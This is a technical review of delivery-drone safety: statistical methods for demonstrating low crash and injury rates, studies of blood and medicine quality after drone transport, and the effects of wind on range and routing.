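Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an operator needs about three million flights without a failure to show that its failure rate is below one in a million. Zipline would need 1,000 days to fly that many at its current 3,000 deliveries a day. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million flights, and two raise it to 6.3 million. Even if nothing had gone wrong in the eighty flights in Manipur and Nagaland, the true failure rate could have been nearly 4%.

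If the count is complete, Zipline's 2.3 million flights without an injury give an upper bound of 1.3 injuries per million flights. That is a substantial result for a company that flies over towns.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for US drivers. If Zipline's drones killed people at that rate, they would have had about a one in four chance of flying 130 million miles without a death. They would need to fly 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are less deadly per mile than cars.

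### Two crashes in Zurich

Nobody has published how many flights the M2 made between the restart of the Swiss service and the second crash, on 9 May 2019, so the total by May is unknown. Dividing the two crashes by the 3,000 flights made by January gives a rate of one crash per 1,500 flights. For a count of two, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2 expected crashes. The true rate could therefore be between one in 12,400 flights and one in 415, a thirtyfold range.

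The missing flight total matters less than the small number of crashes. Adding a hypothetical 500 flights would move the interval only to between one in 14,500 and one in 480. The estimate is also biased upward because the count stops at a crash. If the count had ended on 8 May, it would have included one crash instead of two.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Two drones were lost, but only one fell without a working parachute, and only one was carrying samples. Nobody was injured in the 3,000 flights, which shows only that the injury rate is below one in 1,000.

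Counting different kinds of failure as one total can make a system look safer than it is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. In one example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two misses. A log that records only "four failures" would read the same if all four were misses. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

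A drone's parachute trigger makes the same two kinds of mistake: it can fire needlessly, which loses the delivery, or fail to fire when it should, which endangers people below. Needless firings are hard to identify afterwards, because once the motors stop, nobody can see whether the drone would have flown on safely. An analyst has to work that out from data logged before the motors stopped. The January drone, which was still stable when it lost GPS, is an example.

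### 130,000 deliveries a day

A crash rate that looks small in a trial can mean daily crashes at the scale Zipline wants in Arizona. One crash per 100,000 deliveries would mean 1.3 crashes a day across Phoenix and Tucson. Walsh explains that each delivery could involve three flights: from a charging station to the pickup point, on to the customer, and back to a charger. That makes up to 390,000 flights a day, so one crash per 100,000 flights would mean up to 3.9 crashes a day. An operator that quotes a crash rate per flight should say whether "flight" means a whole delivery or one leg of it.

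If Zipline operated at full capacity with one crash per million deliveries, it would have a crash about every eight days. Keeping crashes to one a year would require a rate below one in 47 million. To demonstrate that rate, Zipline would have to make 142 million deliveries without a crash, which would take three years at full capacity.

Zipline's clean injury record also looks less reassuring at this scale. If the true rate were at the upper bound of 1.3 injuries per million deliveries, somebody would be injured about every six days. Nothing suggests that the rate is that high, but 2.3 million flights are too few to rule it out.

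### Shared causes and unfamiliar conditions

All these calculations assume that flights fail independently, but the paired crashes at Pendleton and Tolleson were not independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for dependence by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the chance that a run fails given that the previous run failed.

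Successful flights can also share a cause. Suppose a fleet makes 3,000 flights a day for 1,000 days without a failure, and the main danger is a type of regional storm. The record covers only 1,000 days of weather, however many drones flew each day. It therefore shows only that such storms occur on fewer than about three days in 1,000, and a single storm could bring down dozens of drones.

The mix of conditions matters in a similar way. If 1% of three million failure-free flights took place in strong gusts, that is only 30,000 flights, and the upper bound on the failure rate in gusts is one in 10,000. If the drones then move to a place where one flight in ten is gusty, the failure rate there could be about one in 100,000, ten times what the three million flights seemed to prove.

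Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. The Indian flights took place in daylight and within air traffic control hours, a different environment from Arizona, where Zipline wants to fly around the clock.

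Zipline's totals appear to combine two different services. UAS Vision's *Zipline Surpasses 2M Deliveries, Raises More than $600M* reports 125 million miles for about two million deliveries, or roughly 60 miles each, which fits long round trips to rural hospitals. It also reports a median flight time of three minutes, enough for three or four miles at the newer drone's cruising speed. Long rural flights probably account for most of the miles, even though a large share of the flights are short. Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring aircraft control failures per flight instead of per hour, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. This measure also suits delivery drones, which have hit cables while climbing away from customers' houses.

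An operator that moves to easier conditions can reuse some of its old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer in the same city, where difficult situations fall from 14% to 9% of the total. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. A drone fleet moving into worse weather could reuse even less of its evidence.

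### Where testing runs out

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The computer would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected time to the first failure to 114 years, but one failure would still be too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

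Researchers have also examined whether engineers could shorten testing by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bug fixes. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t is then

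t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 clean hours are even. The same formula works for flights. Someone who knew only that Zipline had made 2.3 million flights without an injury would give even odds that the next 2.3 million would also be injury-free. At 130,000 deliveries a day, those flights would take about 18 days.

In debugging data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Improvement slows because the worst faults show up early and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

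These arguments are decisive for airliners, which are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Zipline's 130 million miles amount to roughly two million hours if its drones average 65 miles per hour, about 1,500 times too few to demonstrate such a rate. Small drones may not have to meet that standard, and a large fleet could demonstrate a rate of one failure in a million flights. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on how much testing is practical and what else is known about the system.

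Routing software needs less testing time because it makes decisions less often. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years applies to software that makes ten decisions a second. For software that makes one decision a minute, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the figure falls to 1,900 years, which ten thousand processors could complete in about ten weeks. The difficulty is then knowing whether the simulated tests resemble real flight. Littlewood and Strigini make much the same point about cheap computing in their 2011 article.

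Some engineers object to failure rates for software altogether, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* is sceptical of them. Software does not wear out, so it either handles a given input correctly or does not. Butler and Finelli accept this, but reply that the inputs arrive unpredictably. If a trained router always fails in one combination of wind and battery charge, for example, its failure rate is the rate at which drones meet that combination.

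### Starting with prior evidence

The rule of three gives the same result for a carefully engineered drone as for a badly built one with the same flight record. With Bayesian methods, an assessor can start with some confidence in the design, based on other evidence, and update it as flights accumulate. But a convenient choice of starting assumptions can decide the result. Zhao and colleagues use a conservative version, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with them.

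Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and wants to show that it is below a looser limit p. After n clean flights, the worst case is

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues set ε at a hundredth of the human death rate. With 90% prior confidence, the cars need 69 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million by the classical method. With only 10% prior confidence, they need 476 million. Applying the same formula to a drone, with a goal of one failure in 100 million flights and a limit of one in a million, gives:

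| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean flights needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 750,000 |
| 50% | About 3 million |
| 10% | About 5.2 million |

A good prior therefore shortens the test by three-quarters, and a poor one lengthens it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that high confidence could come from simple safety systems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. That seems reasonable, but Matternet and the Swiss regulator's reviewers were confident in the M2's parachute before its rope snapped. An assessor who claims 90% confidence should be able to show that about nine in ten similar systems, approved on similar evidence, turned out well.

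The method also requires much more evidence after a failure. For one claim about self-driving cars with a single death on record, it required 3.9 billion miles, while a standard prior that favoured no particular rate required 1.15 billion. Delivery drones do crash, so the short test is more realistic for injuries than for crashes. These assumptions also can never support a claim stricter than the original goal, however many flights are completed without a failure.

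### When the software changes

A flight record is evidence about the version of the drone that flew. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence to come from the same version of the software, but acknowledges that frequent updates may make the necessary testing infeasible. Discarding all earlier flight records after each update would be wasteful, because the motors, batteries and parachute usually stay the same. However, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse this can make the system.

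Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's record can count toward a new version. In their example, the old version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the 90% prior confidence was in the old version and applies to the new one only through the belief that it is no worse. In the drone example, 99% confidence would require about 200,000 new flights, and 80% would require about 1.9 million.

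Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, likewise found that evidence from before a change helps most while the new version has little experience, and that its value depends on the strength of the analysis comparing the two versions. After a crash and a repair, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recommends keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the count, rather than restarting at zero, and assuming that the repair changed nothing. This approach dates back to work by Littlewood and Wright in 1997. For the M2, it would mean still counting the lake crash even after Matternet duplicated the GPS receiver.

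This reasoning would be hardest to apply to a fleet that adopted a learned router. Every earlier flight would belong to the old version's record, and each retraining would produce another new version. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list retraining among the changes that put old evidence in doubt, but their method covers only changes in the surroundings and leaves software changes to future work.

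An operator's record of successful updates gives only limited assurance that the next one will succeed. Under a formula given by Littlewood and Strigini, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n successes in n attempts, with no other knowledge, is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful retrainings would give 11/12, or about 92%, well short of the 99% that made the old record valuable. If the operator relied only on new flights and retrained every month, 3,000 deliveries a day would give each version about 90,000 flights. Even if none failed, they would show only that the failure rate was below one in 30,000.

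## Cargo tests and clinical studies: what a late or damaged delivery costs

In an operator's flight total, a delivery counts as a success even if heat or shaking ruined the cargo on the way. To check for such damage, laboratories usually divide the cargo into matched pairs, fly one of each pair and compare the two. Other researchers have measured how much time drones save and looked at whether patients benefit.

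### Blood samples

For *Can Unmanned Aerial Systems (Drones) Be Used for the Routine Transport…* (2015), Amukele, Sokoll and colleagues took six tubes of blood from each of 56 volunteers. They drove all 336 tubes to an airfield and flew half of them for 6 to 38 minutes in a small, hand-launched winged drone, then ran 33 common tests back at the hospital. On average, flown and unflown samples differed by 3.2% for glucose and by less than 1% for everything else, and longer flights did no more harm than short ones. Only bicarbonate missed the strictest of four quality standards, because its readings were scattered rather than shifted.

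When the researchers sorted the results into normal and abnormal, the pairs agreed 97% of the time. Agreement fell to 86% for abnormal results, and to 8 out of 14 for abnormal clotting tests. Many of those results probably lay just outside the normal range, where ordinary measurement noise can move a reading across the limit. But volunteers produce few abnormal results, so the study provides little evidence about sick patients' blood. *Pathologic Blood Samples Tolerate Exposure to Vibration and High Turbulence* provides some of that evidence by testing patients' samples in simulated flights. It recommends centrifuging plasma samples after the flight, not before.

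Temperature matters more on long flights. Amukele, Hernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Drone Transport of Chemistry and Hematology Samples over Long Distances*, flew samples from 21 volunteers for three hours and 258 kilometres. Seventeen of 19 tests showed little or no change, but glucose differed by 8% and potassium by 6.2%. The drone had a cooled box, so the flown samples averaged 24.8 °C while those on the ground averaged 27.3 °C. The researchers found that this 2.5 °C difference over a few hours could account for both shifts, so flying itself probably did not cause them.

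Two hospital studies from 2026 suggest that the test for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks out of damaged cells, needs care when samples travel by drone. *Assessment of drone transport for biological samples* (Calomarde-Pastor, Piedra-Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) reports 53 tests on blood and urine from 31 volunteers and 104 patients at a hospital in Badalona, Spain. In the volunteers' flown samples, LDH changed by more than normal variation would explain, probably because some red cells had burst. There was also a problem with glucose in samples that travelled by road.

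*Pre-analytical stability of blood samples transported by drone versus ground* (Brionne, Peyro-Saint-Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared blood samples flown for 20 minutes in Caen, France, with samples carried on foot for 20 minutes. LDH averaged only 9.7 units lower in the flown samples, but the difference within individual pairs ranged from about 98 units lower to 78 higher, and the average LDH level was about 280. A doctor therefore could not safely treat LDH results from flown and unflown samples as interchangeable. Results for the other 22 tests mostly agreed well, but all the flights took place on one June day in good weather.

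### Blood products and medicines

Blood for transfusion has also travelled well by drone. Amukele, Ness and colleagues (2017), in *Drone transportation of blood products*, flew six units each of red cells, platelets and frozen plasma for up to 26.5 minutes and found no damage. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Drones successfully fly blood packs* (2024) describes a randomised trial with ten pairs of red-cell packs in northern England. One pack of each pair flew 68 kilometres and the other went by van, and the quality of the two groups did not differ significantly. The drone took 61 minutes and the van 68. The difference was small partly because the drone took an indirect route over the sea.

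The choice of box can affect the cargo more than the flight does. *Influence of drone carriage material on maintenance of storage temperature* reports average temperatures of 4.7 °C in a foam box, 11.5 °C in an aluminium one and 14.2 °C in a plastic one during simulated drone flights in Malaysia. Most vaccines have to stay between 2 and 8 °C, so only the foam box would have suited them. None of the cargo tests described here flew vaccines, so the evidence for vaccines comes from other chilled cargo.

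Researchers at the University of Southampton have focused on vibration, which can make the proteins in a medicine clump together. For *Quantifying the Effects of Vibration on Medicines in Transit* (Oakey, Waters and colleagues, 2021), they flew insulin in a large winged drone with piston engines and in a six-rotor electric drone. Vibration was up to three times as strong as on the road. A car shakes its cargo mostly below 20 hertz (cycles per second), while the six-rotor drone's blades shook the insulin at 70 to 80 hertz.

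On the winged drone, standard medical packaging made the vibration worse below about 125 to 150 hertz. A package on soft foam behaves like a weight on a spring with a natural frequency f₀. If friction is ignored, the foam multiplies vibration at frequency f by

1 ÷ |1 − (f/f₀)²|

The box amplifies vibration until the frequency f passes 1.41 × f₀, where f₀ is the box's natural frequency. If protection starts at 130 hertz, f₀ is about 92 hertz. The box then increases vibration by only 8% at 25 hertz but triples it at 75 hertz. Whether a box suits a drone therefore depends on the frequencies at which the drone vibrates.

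All the flown insulin passed the standard clarity test. The temperature went outside 2–8 °C several times, but it rose above 8 °C only while staff were moving vials between boxes and fridges.

Zhu, Oakey and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the influence of drone flight on the stability of cancer medicines*, found that three antibodies used against cancer were unchanged after flight too. They recorded vibration of up to 4 g (four times the acceleration of gravity), mostly as the drone switched between hovering and forward flight. They also shook samples hard in laboratory mixers to make sure that their tests would detect damage. Theobald, Zhu and colleagues, in *Stability of medicines transported by cargo drones*, repeated the tests over 60 flights and again found no loss of quality. In its own summary, *Effects of drone flight on payload quality*, Southampton's E-Drone project cautions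 that such trials involved short flights, few drones and few samples, and that no standard test exists.

### Blood deliveries in Rwanda

The best evidence that drones improve a health service comes from Rwanda. Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) analysed 12,733 blood orders that Zipline delivered between March 2017 and December 2019. According to *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*, a systematic review, the average order took 49.6 minutes, including packing, which was 79 minutes faster than estimated driving times and 98 minutes faster than Google Maps times. Both road times are estimates, because nobody drove the same orders for comparison.

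The time saved also varies widely around the average. *Using unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) to improve access to blood* reports a range of 3 to 211 minutes, depending on the hospital. A cancelled flight would hardly matter at the hospital that saves 3 minutes but could be fatal at the one that saves 211. The same review cites a World Health Organization category of emergency in which blood has to arrive within 60 minutes. An average delivery arrives about ten minutes before that limit, so a routing policy can add only about ten minutes of waiting or detours.

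Nisingizwe and colleagues also found that 67% fewer blood units expired, plausibly because a hospital that can get blood within the hour can store less of it. It is less certain whether patients lived longer. *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* traces a widely quoted 51% fall in hospital deaths from bleeding after childbirth to analyses not published in peer-reviewed journals. According to *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa*, 66.9% of surveyed health workers in Ghana said that Zipline had improved emergency response times, but this measures opinion. The same review's figure of 130 premature deaths averted comes from a model.

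### Defibrillators in Sweden

A defibrillator restarts a normal heartbeat with an electric shock, and in a cardiac arrest it has to arrive within minutes. Schierbeck, Hollenberg and colleagues reported in *Automated external defibrillators delivered by drones* that, in a first Swedish pilot study, drones successfully delivered defibrillators in 11 of 12 real alerts. The drone arrived before the ambulance 64% of the time, by a median of 1 minute 52 seconds. In 61 additional test flights, six deliveries failed.

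Schierbeck (2023) then reported on a larger trial, which ran from April 2021 to May 2022 in an area with 200,000 residents.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected cardiac arrests | 211 |
| Drone sent | 72 (34%) |
| Defibrillator delivered | 58 (81% of drones sent) |
| Drone there before the ambulance | About two-thirds of cases, by a median of 3 min 14 s |

A drone therefore arrived first in fewer than one in five of all alerts. When a drone took off but did not deliver, the main reason was that the dispatch centre learned the patient was not in cardiac arrest and cancelled the flight.

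*Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care* lists the rules that prevented dispatchers from sending a drone to 139 alerts. Dispatchers could not send one in the dark, in bad weather, to a no-delivery zone or without air traffic control's approval. The rules also excluded children under eight, arrests caused by injury and arrests that an ambulance crew had witnessed. A better routing policy might let drones fly safely in slightly worse weather or around a closed area, but most of these rules would still have applied.

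The trial showed that a drone can arrive first, but it was far too small to measure how many lives that saves. The defibrillator advised a shock for only two people, one of whom survived (Medical Xpress, 2023).

### The days when nothing flew

A blood service in Shenzhen, China, has published a rare count of the days its drones were grounded. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *5G intelligent airport platform for UAV blood transport in Shenzhen China*, recorded 11,784 flights to 15 hospitals over 20 months. Flights ran normally on only 318 of the 549 days in their table. Airspace restrictions stopped them on 152 days, weather on 59 and equipment failure on two. Even with almost perfectly reliable drones, an operator could still leave hospitals dependent on vans about two days in five.

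Ning and colleagues report no late, overheated or damaged deliveries. However, they analysed only successful flights, and they did not count a switch to road transport in bad weather as an adverse event if the blood still arrived in time. They also checked only 236 temperature records. By the rule of three, the true problem rate could still be up to 1.3% of deliveries even with no problems in 236 records. For frozen plasma they had only 29 records, so the rate could be up to about 10%, and the warmest plasma reached the 0 °C limit.

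The time savings also look overstated. The drones saved an average of 46.8 minutes in rush hour, but their times covered only take-off to landing, while the van times also included the trip from the hospital to fetch the blood.

The other studies have a similar gap. The Caen team flew only in permitted weather, and the Swedish drones did not fly at night. The cargo researchers examined what arrived, but none of them tested blood or medicine after an aborted flight, a parachute landing or a long hold in gusts. A routing policy's choices would matter most to the cargo in those situations.

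### Limits for each cargo

A drone's manufacturer may see little difference between loads. At a hospital pilot in Illinois, the drone company Valqari told CAP Today that supplies, samples and blood products were equivalent as long as they weighed less than 18 pounds (8 kilograms). That is reasonable for an autopilot, but a routing policy needs to know what is in the box. The studies suggest these starting points:

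| Cargo | Time | Temperature | Evidence on vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Before the ambulance | Set by the device's maker | Set by the device's maker |
| Red cells | 60 minutes in an emergency | 2–10 °C | No damage on a 61-minute journey |
| Platelets | 60 minutes in an emergency | 20–24 °C | No damage in up to 26.5 minutes |
| Blood samples | Amukele and colleagues had every result within 8 hours | 15–25 °C in Caen | LDH can change |
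| Insulin, cancer antibodies | 5 hours from manufacture for some made-to-order medicines | 2–8 °C | Antibodies unchanged at up to 4 g |

Red cells and platelets cannot share a compartment, because the right temperature for one is wrong for the other.

The vibration column lists levels that cargo has survived, which are not necessarily safe limits. European distribution rules for medicines do not require anyone to monitor vibration. A parachute landing also exposes cargo to a sudden shock. A Matternet M2 under its parachute lands at up to 5 metres per second. If the drone and its packaging crumple by 5 centimetres (an invented figure), the average deceleration is 5² ÷ (2 × 0.05) = 250 metres per second squared, or about 25 g. That is six times the strongest vibration in the antibody flights, though it lasts only a fiftieth of a second. Until somebody tests medicines at that level, a pharmacist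 has good reason to discard any recovered after a parachute landing.

### Cargo after an emergency landing

If a drone drops a box of blood samples, they can infect whoever opens it. Grote, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) checked 44,000 medicines in *Challenges for the Drone Logistics Sector in Complying with Dangerous Goods Regulations* and found that about 10% count as dangerous goods. Since 2021, European and British rules have let many drones carry such goods only in a crash-protected container. In the British test, the container falls onto hard ground from 122 metres, or from a lower height if that is high enough for it to reach its top falling speed. It must not split, and it must hold liquids for eight hours in the position most likely to leak. Three identical containers have to pass.

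Grote and colleagues tried to adapt an insulated bag that the National Health Service already uses. Their version kept sand in but leaked water. They learned that Italian and Portuguese regulators were reluctant to accept the British test because it drops the container alone, while in a real fall the drone might land on top of it. The British certifier replied that the drone's hold might just as easily cushion the impact.

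In 2023 the UK exempted ordinary patient samples, the most common biohazard on medical drones, from the container rule, possibly because hardly any approved containers were on sale. The samples still need three layers of packaging, but they no longer have to travel in a container that has passed the drop test.

Medicines also attract thieves. Oakey and colleagues note that European rules require wholesalers to protect medicines from theft and tampering, and to show that they did not spoil in transit. The cargo therefore needs a locked box with a tracker and a temperature logger, and someone to collect it after an emergency landing. The samples from Lake Zurich were intact after three days underwater, but blood that old is useless for many tests. The sender should dispatch a replacement as soon as the drone comes down, without waiting to see what can be salvaged. Among emergency landing places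 that are equally safe for people nearby, a routing policy should favour one that a person can reach before the cargo expires.

### A four-minute detour

Suppose gusts lie on the direct route, and flying around them adds four minutes.

With a defibrillator on board, Karolinska Institutet's *Drones delivered defibrillators to patients with suspected cardiac arrests* gives the cost: each minute without treatment cuts the chance of survival by about 10%. Take a patient with a 30% chance of surviving if the drone flies direct (an invented figure), and an ambulance 3 minutes 14 seconds behind it, the median in the Swedish trial. If the drone is d minutes late, the chance is

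30% × 0.9^d, until the ambulance arrives at d = 3.2

A two-minute detour lowers the chance to 24%. A four-minute detour lowers it to 21%, the same as if no drone had flown, because the ambulance gets there first with its own defibrillator. The four-minute detour still exposes the people below to the drone, so the policy should either send the drone by the direct route or keep it on the ground. To choose between them, the policy needs the ambulance's expected arrival time.

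Much less is at stake in most alerts. The defibrillator advised a shock in two of the 58 Swedish deliveries. At that rate, if the chance of survival fell by nine percentage points for each such patient, about three more people would die per 1,000 deliveries, although two patients are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

A four-minute detour with a routine blood sample takes less than 1% of the eight hours within which Amukele and colleagues finished their tests, and their 38-minute flights did no more harm to samples than their 6-minute ones. The detour does the patient no measurable harm unless the sample misses a laboratory run. A crash would require another blood draw and delay the diagnosis, so even a small reduction in the risk of crashing justifies the detour. If the designer of a learned policy sets the same penalty per minute of delay for every cargo, the penalty will be too low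 for the defibrillator or too high for the blood sample.

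## Wind: measurements, wind-tunnel tests and what route planners assume

A routing policy can weigh a detour around gusts only if it has data on where the gusts are and how flying through them would affect the drone. Even steady wind uses up time and battery, and manufacturers usually quote a drone's range for still air.

### Headwinds and range

A drone's speed over the ground is its airspeed (its speed through the air) minus any headwind. At an airspeed of 16 metres per second, a headwind of 8 cuts the ground speed to 8, half its value in calm air. The same wind raises the ground speed to 24 on the way home, but this does not make up the loss, because the drone spends longer flying against the wind than with it. For a distance D each way, airspeed v and wind w:

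total time = D/(v − w) + D/(v + w) = (2D/v) × 1/(1 − (w/v)²)

If the wind blows along the route at half the drone's airspeed (w/v = 0.5, where w is wind speed and v is airspeed), a round trip takes 1.33 times as long as in calm air. A crosswind of the same speed also adds time, because the drone has to point partly into it to stay on its line. The factor is then 1/√(1 − (w/v)²), or 1.15.

The STSB lists the Matternet M2 with a cruise speed of 16 metres per second, a wind limit of 8 metres per second with gusts of 12, and a still-air range of 15 kilometres with a 2-kilogram load. The drone flies 15 kilometres in 15.6 minutes in still air, but covers only 7.5 kilometres in that time against an 8-metre-per-second headwind. A 7.5-kilometre route therefore uses half the battery on a calm day and all of it in a headwind within the limit.

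By the same figures, a fully loaded drone flying the 5.8-kilometre route over Lake Zurich would use 39% of its battery in calm air and 77% in the headwind. The headwind would lengthen the flight from 6 minutes to 12.

These calculations assume that the drone keeps its airspeed constant. An autopilot that holds ground speed instead has to fly at 24 metres per second through the air to maintain a ground speed of 16. Drag grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so it rises to 2.25 times its calm-air value, and the power needed to overcome it to 3.4 times. Total power rises less, because a multi-rotor drone also uses a lot of power to stay up. If overcoming drag took a quarter of the power in calm air (an invented share), the leg would use 59% more energy than in calm air, compared with 100% more at constant airspeed.

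Holding ground speed can therefore save battery, but it brings the drone closer to its other limits. A multi-rotor drone moves forward by tilting, and the M2's software limits the tilt to 20 degrees. If the drone needed 10 degrees in calm air (also an invented figure), it would need about 22 degrees to fly at 24 metres per second, so it would reach its tilt limit, slow down and arrive later than planned. In a 12-metre-per-second gust, holding ground speed would require an airspeed of 28 metres per second, just under the M2's never-exceed speed of 30.

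Some planners leave out wind's effect on flight time. *Integrating drones into NHS patient diagnostic logistics systems* (Oakey, Grote and colleagues, 2022) modelled drones collecting samples from doctors' surgeries around Southampton, and assumed that differences in travel time would "largely average out" over a return flight. The drone cruised at 21 metres per second and could fly in winds of up to 10 metres per second. By the formula above, a 5-metre-per-second wind along the route adds 6% to the round-trip time, which is small enough to ignore, but a 10-metre-per-second wind adds 29%.

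### Gusts, buildings and height

A gust is a change in the wind that lasts for seconds. Aviation standards often represent one as a smooth rise to a peak and a smooth fall back to zero. Suppose a crosswind gust is 50 metres long and peaks at 4 metres per second, the difference between the M2's steady and gust limits. At 16 metres per second, the drone crosses it in 3.1 seconds. The gust's average strength is half its peak, so a drone that moved with the air would drift about 6 metres. That much drift could cause a collision beside a crane, though it would hardly matter over a lake. A good autopilot would prevent most of it.

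Gusts can also push motors to their maximum power, which engineers call saturation. The autopilot controls tilt by speeding up some motors and slowing others. If a heavy load and a headwind already require nearly full power, a motor may be unable to speed up enough when a gust arrives. The drone then loses height or tips over, even if its battery has plenty of charge and its position estimate is correct.

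Wind speeds up around the walls and roof edges of buildings, turns along streets and breaks into eddies downwind. *Urban Wind Effects on UAV Operations in Building-Dense Low-Altitude Airspace* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models these flows in Shanghai and Beijing and compares short simulated flights by a light drone with and without the wind. In one Shanghai example, the drone started about 60 metres from the nearest building and flew for six seconds at 8 metres per second, enough to cover 48 metres in calm air. None of the calm-air flights reached the building, but some of the flights in wind hit its edge.

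Cao and colleagues scored closeness to obstacles from 0 to 1. At 80 metres over Shanghai, wind left the median score almost unchanged, but raised it by at least 0.012 in the most affected tenth of locations. The score does not convert into a collision probability. The largest increases depended mainly on how close the obstacles already were and how sharply the wind changed from one spot to the next, and less on average wind speed. A route planned only to avoid strong wind could therefore bypass a breezy river but still pass close to a building corner where the wind changes abruptly. The model represents the autopilot only by scaling the drift, so it cannot show whether a real drone would have recovered in time.

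Wind also strengthens with height. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, uses a standard approximation in which wind speed grows with height to the power 1/7. If an instrument on a 10-metre mast reads 6 metres per second, the wind at 84 metres, where UPS Flight Forward plans its M2 routes, is about

6 × (84/10)^(1/7) = 8.1 metres per second

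Staff who rely on the mast would think the wind was well within the M2's limit and send the drone into wind just above that limit. The battery could then run out early.

Near the ground, wind is slower but less steady. In Huang's detailed simulation of airflow over open ground, the average wind fell from 8.8 metres per second at a height of 20 metres to 5.1 at about 1 metre, while its typical fluctuation grew from 0.64 to 1.15. A landing drone has to cope with both changes within seconds. *Deployment, dispatch, and delivery*, a review of defibrillator drones, found delivery success rates between 81% and 100% in 18 studies. Causes of failure included wind above the drone's limit and a wind direction that disrupted the landing.

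A drone that drops its package doesn't have to land at the delivery site, but it still needs a good wind estimate. Zipline's winged drone uses the wind speed and direction around the delivery spot to time its parachute drop, according to *Demonstration of autonomous fixed-wing drone delivery of prescribed medications in remote islands*, an account of a project in Japan. To illustrate with invented figures, if a package floats for five seconds in wind 3 metres per second stronger than estimated, it lands 15 metres off target.

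### How often wind keeps drones on the ground

*Weather constraints on global drone flyability* (Gao, Hugenholtz and colleagues, 2021) compared ten years of hourly weather data with manufacturers' limits for two classes of drone. The common class could fly in winds up to 10 metres per second but not in rain. The weather-resistant class used the limits of Zipline's drone, which allow flight in winds up to 14 metres per second and in heavy rain.

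| | Common drone | Weather-resistant drone |
|---|---|---|
| Flyable hours per day, world median | 5.7 | 20.4 |
| Flyable hours per day in daylight, world median | 2.0 | 12.3 |
| Share of time flyable, median of the 100 largest cities | 64% | 99.5% |
| Share of time too windy, median over land | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The world medians include the oceans, so the city figures are more relevant to hospitals. Rain grounded the common drone far more often than wind did. The M2's wind limit of 8 metres per second is lower than that of either class, so wind would ground it more often.

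These figures probably understate the effect of wind, because Gao and colleagues used hourly values averaged over areas about 27 kilometres across and left out gusts. To allow for gusts, Cao and colleagues add 3.5 standard deviations to the average wind speed, a rule from wind engineering. By that rule, wind averaging 8 metres per second has gusts of 12 when the standard deviation is 1.14, or 14% of the average. Huang tests drones at values from 5% to 20%, so 14% is not extreme. Gusts can therefore exceed the M2's limit during an hour when the average wind speed looks flyable.

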